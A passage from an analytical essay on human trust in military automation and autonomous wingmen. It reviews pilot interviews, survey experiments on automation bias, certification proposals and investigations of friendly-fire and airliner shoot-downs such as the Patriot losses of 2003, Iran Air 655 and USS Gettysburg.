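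The closest equivalent for weapons would be an automatic hold, which blocks a shot when the software thinks the target is friendly. Suppose pilots try to take 10,000 shots, and 1 per cent of them are aimed at friendly aircraft by mistake. The hold stops 95 per cent of those, and also stops 1 per cent of the shots at real enemies:

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ correct holds}, \qquad 9{,}900 \times 0.01 = 99 \text{ wrong holds}$$

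If shooting a friend is 20 times as bad as sparing an enemy, the hold prevents 1,900 units of harm and causes 99, which makes it an excellent system by that measure. But about half of its interventions would let an enemy go, and the pilot could not tell at the time which ones, so pilots would have a strong reason to switch the hold off. With Auto GCAS, a pilot who has just been pulled out of a dive can look down and see the ground. An air force that wanted the hold's protection would probably have to rank preventing fratricide above not impeding the mission, reversing the order that made Auto GCAS acceptable.

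## Interviews with pilots and survey experiments

No squadron is known to fly with an automatic hold like that, so researchers have to ask crews to imagine how they would treat it. The same is true of uncrewed wingmen that make their own decisions. Researchers can interview and survey pilots years before these aircraft enter service, but the answers show what people expect to feel, or what they do at a desk.

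### Pilots who see themselves as parents

Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers had set questions but could follow up on the answers. They then used thematic analysis to find ideas that recurred across the interviews.

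The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not trust it less if it did something unethical. Once they thought it had matured, a similar act would probably lower their trust.

This sounds like a double standard, but it can be good calibration. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine is defective, and that a defective machine gets half of its hard decisions wrong. A sound but immature machine gets 20 per cent of them wrong, and a sound mature one 0.1 per cent. After one wrong decision, the chance that the machine is defective is:

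$$\text{immature: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.22 \qquad \text{mature: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.98$$

A pilot learns much more from a mistake that should almost never happen than from one that was always likely. But an immature autonomous wingman that attacks the wrong vehicle does as much harm as a mature one, so a pilot who is patient with its mistakes should also not let it use weapons.

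Feeling responsible might make pilots watch the machine more closely, but it doesn't determine what they should be held responsible for, particularly when they had no time to intervene. The CCA test pilot in War on the Rocks wants the Air Force to define this responsibility clearly, and thinks operators will otherwise have no reason to trust these systems. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, warn against applying human ideas of ethics to AI at all. Comparing the machine to a child does seem misleading, because children grow up into people who can take the blame. Lopez and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty in what the pilots told them, in which the teammate was either too childlike to bear moral responsibility or so advanced that its decisions might be incomprehensible.

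To trust a mature machine again after it acted unethically, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation, though they doubted they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. Such a statement is much easier to provide than an explanation but is much weaker evidence, because a programmer can make any machine announce that it is improving. Developers could give better evidence by running the corrected software through the same situation several hundred times.

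Experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that an apology or denial alone does little to restore trust in an autonomous teammate. In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 40 teams through three simulated missions, each team with two people and an autonomous teammate. On every mission the teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or issued a denial. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* describes focus groups held after a similar task. The violations reduced trust, and neither apologies nor denials repaired it, although participants thought they could still trust the teammate to perform its tasks. The pilots had asked for an explanation and signs of improvement, and an apology may include neither, so these results don't contradict what the pilots said.

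Fourteen interviews are enough to learn what views pilots hold, but far too few to show how common each view is. If one pilot in five holds a view, the chance that at least one of 14 randomly chosen pilots holds it is about 96 per cent. But if ten of the 14 expressed a view, the true share among all pilots could be anywhere from about 42 to 92 per cent.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from a machine

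A survey experiment can reach far more people than interviews can, and record what they do as well as what they say. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran one with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official quoted earlier on Directive 3000.09.

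Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, followed by ten real ones. In these they had 10 or 7 seconds for a first answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

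- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the advice was correct

In a ninth condition there was no advice and no chance to switch.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to rise and then fall with a person's background in AI. People who know nothing about AI would avoid it, people who know a little would overestimate it, and people who know a lot would use it about as much as it deserved. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident about a subject because they don't know enough to see what they are missing. Their statistical model gave these chances that a person would switch after advice from an AI:

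| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19 per cent | 29 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Experience of programming and AI applications | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 18 per cent |
| All three combined | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |

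The rise is fairly small, and the right-hand end of the curve is shaky. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. For the combined index $x$, which runs from 0 to 1, the published coefficients imply roughly this curve for the chance $p$ of switching:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} + 1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

The curve gives 16 per cent at $x = 1$, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, where it gives about 19 per cent. By that estimate, the people who knew most about AI switched at almost the same rate as those who knew nothing.

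Switching rates can't show which of these groups was better calibrated, because they count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. An appendix to Horowitz and Kahn's paper has better evidence, from participants who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the relevant switches were improvements, which is close to chance. Among those with more background, the share was nearly 70 per cent, so knowledge of AI may have helped these people tell good advice from bad.

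Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points on average. When the adviser was an AI, the description mainly affected participants who already trusted AI more than most. Those who trusted it less largely ignored the description, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Less skilled participants also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

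The description was also uninformative, though participants couldn't know this. Both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice. Given what the researchers had said, it was sensible to rely more on the "extensively tested" adviser, but doing so didn't help participants.

#### Can the public stand in for aircrew?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that their results from the public can apply to military personnel. They saw no reason to expect the public to identify aircraft differently from the fairly junior personnel who would do this kind of work. The practice scores are a reason to expect a difference, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, without any time limit, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Taking advice puts much less accuracy at risk for people who can barely do a task than for a pilot who recognises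 aircraft well.

Participants had a time limit for their first identification, but Horowitz and Kahn describe no limit for deciding whether to accept the advice. Participants were not flying, and nobody died from their mistakes. The experiment is decent evidence that general attitudes to AI affect whether people take its advice, but its switching rates are very weak evidence of how often pilots would switch in a fighter cockpit.

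### The same test at West Point

Published surveys of serving fighter crews from 2025 and 2026 seem to be scarce. Officer cadets are a closer comparison than the general public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

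The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the matched public sample. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages seem to include trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups. The cadets' lower rate is more impressive because they were probably right more often before seeing the advice,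 and so had more chances to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms far more often than they overtrust them. That figure seems too high. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have contained correct advice, and the researchers count 229 rejections. But if the cadets were as accurate as in practice, their own answer was wrong in only about 59 of those 258 trials, and even guessing would have produced only about 129 wrong answers. Most of the 229 were probably trials in which cadets already had the right answer, received advice that matched it, and kept their answer. The study is good evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but it doesn't show how common undertrust was in either group.

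It also leaves open why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may have helped. But in their analysis, AI background did not significantly predict whether a person followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after controlling for it. The cadets may have taken a military task more seriously. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. And Army cadets aged about 22 still differ from experienced aircrew, though they probably resemble them more than a random adult does.

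### Earning trust as a crew member does

Practitioners tend to ask instead what a machine would have to do before they would fly with it. In an article prompted by the first refuelling of a crewed jet from the Navy's MQ-25 drone in 2021, naval aviators writing for the U.S. Naval Institute answer that it should qualify the way people and aircraft already do. Wings certify that a pilot has passed a long and well-understood course of training. Before each flight, the crew checks the aircraft, and a plane captain, the sailor responsible for its condition, signs for it.

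The aviators want the same for autonomous wingmen. Certification would cover a particular combination of software, aircraft and mission, just as a qualified F/A-18 pilot isn't qualified to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft. Students would train with the machines in flight school, perhaps by practising formation flying behind one. The machine would report its own faults and have what the aviators call "humility", meaning that crews could tell which conditions make its decisions less reliable and how it will respond to them. Specialists would check it before flight and explain its decisions. Their explanations would partly help pilots who doubted they could understand a machine's reasoning, but would be of little use during the flight.

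Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, an F/A-18 tactics instructor, made a similar case in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* in 2025. He called a pilot's wings "a sign of trust" and wanted to be able to debrief a machine as he would a human wingman, asking why it did one thing and not another. He accepted that much of the training must be simulated, because CCAs may fly dozens or hundreds of miles away, out of their pilots' sight. But he insisted on some live flying, and compared it to having crews fire a real missile on a range so that they are comfortable with it before they need it.

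Comfort is not calibration, however. One successful flight may reassure a pilot enormously while revealing almost nothing about how often the machine fails. Frank Kendall's argument for simulators with human crews, which he made in July 2026, is stronger on this point because it rests on numbers. He told the meeting that Military Times covered that they are the best tool for learning to use CCAs because crews can complete more trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails in fewer than 1 per cent of battles, a crew would need to see about 300 battles in a row without a failure:

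$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

That is practical in a simulator but close to impossible in the air. Live exercises can then show what the simulator got wrong. Kendall also looks forward to one of these, Red Flag, the Air Force's main large-scale air combat exercise. Simulation and live exercises work well together, provided nobody treats a few live flights as proof of reliability.

The comparison with human crew has a weakness, because an autonomous aircraft's software can change overnight and a human wingman's habits rarely do. Kendall recalled that the testers of the AI-flown F-16 he rode in would collect data from a flight, run a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and fly again the next day. This is an excellent way to improve the software, but it means that the aircraft a pilot trusted on Monday may behave somewhat differently on Tuesday. The Mitchell Institute's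 2025 podcast *CCA and Pilots* presents debriefing as a way to keep training the autonomy after landing, which adds to the problem. Under the naval aviators' rule, every significant change would need at least a partial new certificate.

Examiners who certify human pilots also take a lot of knowledge for granted. They don't need to test whether a student knows that an airliner is full of people. Software could pass every item in the same syllabus without any equivalent knowledge, so a course for machines would have to test many things that flight schools don't teach.

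### Answers from people who have not used the system

Nearly all of these opinions are about machines that the respondents had never flown with in combat, and often had never flown with at all. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues surveyed 12 employees of a defence contractor, all with military command-and-control experience, about a planned and barely existing network to link the sensors of all the US services. When asked how its teams are structured, five gave some version of "I don't know". The open-ended question allowed that answer, but if the survey had asked them to rate their trust in those teams from 1 to 5, most would probably have picked a number.

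The squadron pilots in the 142-person survey on Auto GCAS at least had the system in their jets, and Wang and colleagues' five Canadian testers had worked on the autonomous aeroplane they described. Their answers deserve more weight as evidence of how trust develops, although both groups had reasons to be favourable.

Institutions also make some answers easier to give than others. At the Air & Space Forces Association panel *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey summed up his five-year vision as "creating high trust human machine teams" that would rapidly increase lethality and speed. High trust is only desirable if the machines warrant it. Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft* quotes Andrew Hunter, then the service's head of acquisition, on the "strong leadership support" needed to overcome "cultural barriers". A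 pilot who hears doubt described as a cultural barrier may reasonably keep quiet about it. None of the studies here measured how often that happens. Pilots also face the opposite pressure, because they have a reputation to protect as people who don't need a machine's help.

After flight tests of an AI agent in a Swedish Gripen fighter in 2025, Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said it was "not a given" that a pilot could beat an AI-supported opponent, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. He is well placed to judge, but Saab has a commercial interest because it sells the Gripen. A pilot could also think an enemy's AI would be hard to beat without being willing to let an AI fly their own jet.

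Even a sincere answer may not predict what someone does. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers can endorse weapons they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. It could be one if officers are suppressing doubts their superiors should hear. But officers could also be making a sensible judgement that an unreliable drone is still better than sending a crew. A survey that asks only about trust, or only about approval, can't distinguish these cases.

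Researchers could supplement interviews and surveys by recording what crews do. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* suggests monitoring operators along with the AI, as some carmakers use cameras to check that drivers are paying attention while the car drives itself. Researchers could then compare a pilot's stated trust with how often that pilot checked or overrode the machine, and compare both with how often the machine was wrong. Pilots may leave the machine in control more than they would like if they know their commanders will see the recordings, so an air force would have to keep the data out of performance reviews for it to be reliable.

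## Investigations of aircraft shot down by mistake

Unlike surveys and interviews, investigations of shoot-downs often record how a real crew responded to a machine's output when lives depended on it. Most of these crews were soldiers at a missile battery or sailors in a ship's control room, so their cases can't show how someone would decide while also flying a jet. The cases are still the closest record of the decision a pilot would face if asked to approve a CCA's shot, because the crews used automation to decide, in minutes or less, whether to shoot at an aircraft.

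To show that a crew trusted a machine too much, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as test results, training or warnings from before the shot. The crew's acceptance of a wrong label isn't enough, because they may have had no time to do anything else.

| Case | Deaths | Machine or equipment error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | Radar gave no warning of two missiles | Crew left a defensive gun on standby |
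| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Display did not show whether aircraft were climbing | Crew reported a climbing airliner as descending |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Patriot labelled the jet a missile; the jet's IFF had failed | Army trained crews to fire early and trust the label |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Patriot tracked a missile that did not exist | An officer gave an order that led to a launch |
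| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | Radar showed the airliner in the wrong direction | Crew had not realigned the radar, and fired without permission |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | 0 | Equipment failures | Crew took a friendly jet for a missile |

People aboard the two airliners account for 466 of the 506 deaths.

### The Tornado whose IFF was silent

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile destroyed it and killed the pilot and navigator.

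The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at them. They interrogated it with IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

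Patriot's computer mislabelled the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types of these missiles in use around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the threat from Iraq. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every such label was wrong.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have saved the jet if its whole transponder had lost power.

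The lack of an IFF reply added little evidence that the track was a missile, because the computer had already used it to classify the track, but the crew must have seen it as confirmation. Calling someone who could see more of the sky would have given them an independent check. However, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

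The inquiry reports that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not trained to spot false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the Tornado's path changed. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training. This is good evidence that the Army overtrusted Patriot before the shot. It is much harder to accuse the crew of overtrust, because they carried out the check available to them and had never been told about the fault.

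US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody. It concluded that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the jet's transponder had failed, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for that.

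### A missile that may never have existed

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. In automatic mode, Patriot attacks a target unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that units left the system in this mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and later studied its mistaken shootdowns for the Army.

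On 2 April, a Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile over central Iraq. According to Hawley, it was a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

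In Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and their command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered two launches. This account makes White's death a case of overtrust, since people fired because they believed a wrong label. In Hawley's account, the cause was confusion about the operating mode, because the director didn't mean to fire and was wrong about what the system would do next.

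The two accounts may be partly compatible. Ding reports that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. That would also explain why the batteries agreed, and why their agreement was worth so little. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a track is a missile, and that each battery correctly labels 95 per cent of missiles and wrongly labels 5 per cent of everything else. The chance that the track really is a missile is then:

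$$\text{one report: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68$$

$$\text{two independent reports: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.95^2}{0.1 \times 0.95^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.98$$

If both batteries err for the same reason, the second report adds no information and the chance stays at 0.68. Operators who treat the reports as independent will be almost certain, even though nearly a third of such tracks are false. The same would apply if several CCAs that share software all classified a contact as hostile.

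Investigators also disagreed about blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

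#### Where the Army's confidence came from

Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything on the radar was a threat, and a wasted interceptor hardly mattered. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where Hawley found its software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

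The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The Army was pleased with automatic mode after the war and, according to Hawley, then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

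Hawley is praising his own foresight, and the 1992 version was unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check how specific his prediction was. But the test results that Ding cites also support his account. The evidence of overtrust is therefore stronger for Patriot than for any other system in this group, if "overtrust" refers to the organisation that wrote the training and chose the mode.

Between the two losses, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his jet. He believed the battery was an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriot because it locked on to them so often. The pilot misjudged whose radar had locked on to him, an error that did not require a wrong label on a screen.

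### Iran Air 655 and the data nobody used

In the Patriot cases people acted on a machine's errors, but the machine was largely right when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. About four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

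The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and helps direct weapons, held correct data showing that the airliner was climbing. The airliner was also flying within a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew instead concluded that it was descending at fighter speed, perhaps to attack. The captain, Will Rogers, thought he was defending his ship against an F-14.

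Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also repeated the crew's errors in public when he first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statement with the later findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, which determined that the airliner had been climbing inside its corridor at 400 to 475 mph.

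#### How "climbing" became "descending"

One explanation is that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that Rogers asked for an update on track number 4474, which had been the airliner's. The Aegis computer had since switched the airliner to the number that another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it, and had then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. The reply was that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

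The speeds fit this explanation fairly well. Crowe's first figure of more than 500 mph matches the Navy jet's speed of 450 knots (about 518 mph), not the airliner's closing speed of 360 knots (about 414 mph). That doesn't prove the mix-up produced the figure, since a stressed crew could have misread the speed in other ways. Ding treats the reassignment as possible and mentions another theory, that someone mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

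Either mistake would have been easier to catch if the display had shown whether an aircraft was climbing. It showed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. An operator might see 11,200 feet, deal with something else for 20 seconds, and then see 12,000. The operator would have to remember the first number to work out that the aircraft was climbing at 2,400 feet a minute. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems, told Ding that he had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it.

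This was mainly a failure to use good machine information. It can hardly be called undertrust, because nobody aboard seems to have read the correct altitude trend and disbelieved it. Fogarty's team emphasised stress, while the Navy and Congress pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence to fit it. Ding reports that later studies gave more weight to overload and awkward displays. These explanations overlap, because expectations influence people most when the evidence against them is hard to find.

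The clearest misjudgement about a machine was made on another ship, Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the contact climbing gradually with none of an F-14's electronic emissions, and judged it to be an airliner. He kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its newer Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. Carlson was right about the radar's data, but he overestimated how well the radar, display and crew worked together, and telling an airliner from a fighter required all three.

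Some of the confidence in Aegis may have come from easy tests. Ding reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, criticized the sea tests because threats came from a predictable area and other aircraft left just before a test began. Crews could work out what was coming, from where and when, so good results were weak evidence of how they would handle a civilian aircraft that appeared during a gunfight. The office had done its interviews before the shoot-down, so hindsight can't have shaped them.

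### Waiting too long on the Stark

On 17 May 1987, fourteen months before Vincennes fired too soon, an Iraqi jet launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles at another American ship in the Gulf, the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Stark's crew had known about the jet well before the attack but never fired. Iraqi aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack shipping, and the United States did not regard Iraq as an enemy. The crew was still trying to radio the pilot when the missiles were on their way.

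Stark's radar did not warn of the missiles, and a lookout saw one only seconds before it hit. The Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles at close range, was on standby. Navy investigators blamed the captain and his watch team for failing to prepare the ship's defences, and the captain and the tactical action officer left the Navy.

Stark's crew seem to have misjudged the Iraqi pilot's intentions, not the Phalanx's reliability. Leaving the gun on standby does not establish undertrust, because a crew that saw no need for it would do the same. If they did trust a machine too much, it was the radar, because they took an empty screen to mean that nothing was coming.

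A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia provides a clearer example of a silent machine. In February 1991 it failed to engage an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Its software counted time in tenths of a second and lost roughly 0.000000095 seconds at each count, because a computer can't store a tenth exactly in binary. After 100 hours of continuous running:

$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

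A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched for it in the wrong place, and the crew had no sign that anything was wrong. Ding reports that specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

The attack on the Stark probably made the Vincennes shootdown more likely. After the attack, the Navy stressed that captains should not wait to be hit, and Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, knew what had happened to the Stark's captain, who had not fired before his ship was hit. In terms of the threshold formula, the attack lowered the certainty a captain would require before firing. That may have been reasonable against Iraqi and Iranian warplanes, but airliners also flew a busy route over the same water.

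### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. But its authorities had left the airspace open, and other airliners had already departed that morning.

According to the 2021 final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north. The radar's directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner coming from the airport seemed to be approaching from the south-west. The operator reported the target but did not get through to his command centre. He fired without its permission, which he was supposed to have. A second missile followed about 30 seconds later.

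Misalignment only partly explains the mistake, because it rotates every track around the radar by the same angle but leaves distance, height and speed unchanged. Those readings would still have shown an aircraft climbing at an airliner's speed, near an airport with scheduled departures. Like the crew of Vincennes, the operator had some correct information from his system, but the direction it gave him was badly wrong.

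The misalignment was a human error that then caused the equipment to give the wrong direction. Iran has not published enough to establish whether the operator also overtrusted his display. Nobody has shown that he had a reason to doubt the direction, or that he considered the other readings. A Canadian forensic team, which reported later in 2021, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but strongly criticized Iran for explaining so little. It held the officials who placed an operator in that position under an open airway mostly responsible. Calling this case "overtrust" would be a judgment made in hindsight, and would distract from the decision not to close the airspace.

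### Friendly jets in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier it was protecting, USS Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the attack from the cockpit. The pilot, whose jet was set up as a refuelling tanker, first thought the cruiser's missile was chasing a Houthi weapon, but then it turned towards him. Both of the jet's crew members survived, and a second jet narrowly escaped.

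The Navy released its investigation a year later. In a statement quoted by Janes, it named three contributing causes:

- the ship and the rest of the carrier group had trained together too little
- sailors aboard the cruiser gave too little "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake
- the carrier group lacked cohesion

All three concern people. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the 152-page report itself, also describes a long pattern of equipment failures. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

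The Navy's three causes do not include excessive trust in a machine. Sailors who keep quiet may be deferring to the computer, to the captain or to both, and an observer could not tell which from their silence. A single misidentification might be a freak event, but the near miss was the second in one night, which suggests that the problem applied to friendly jets in general.

#### What is public about the F-15Es

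Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences firing during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

Most other details come from unnamed officials. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the Kuwaiti jet may have been responding to Iranian drones. Air Data News later reported that neither government had confirmed what fired on the F-15Es and that both said the case was still under investigation.

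In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that they dated their mission to the second day of the war, which began on 28 February. By the calendar, that was 1 March, but the F-15Es were shot down shortly after 7 a.m. Kuwait time on 2 March. The pilots may have been counting in 24-hour periods from the start of the war, but they also had an obvious propaganda motive.

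If a fighter pilot did fire, this case would be the most relevant to air combat. Investigators would need to establish what the Hornet's display showed, whether the F-15Es responded to IFF, and whether the pilot saw them before he fired. Until they publish findings on those points, nobody can tell whether a system gave him misleading information, so the case supports no conclusion about trust.

### What changed afterwards

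The British changed the aircraft after the Tornado was shot down. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures are cheap and specific, and neither requires better judgement under fire. But they protect only friendly aircraft that carry IFF equipment.

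Most of the American changes were to Patriot. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that classifies and correlates tracks better. The links address the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado, and better correlation might have prevented the false track of 2 April. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and a repair of the encrypted IFF mode. That mode had performed badly in exercises for years, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

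Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. Trainees now learn to question its labels. The Army's statement describes operators' training as extensive and highly realistic, but Hawley, writing 13 years later, found that it was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they were proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept appearing in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's account is more credible here because he was reporting results his own employer did not want, while the Army was defending its weapon.

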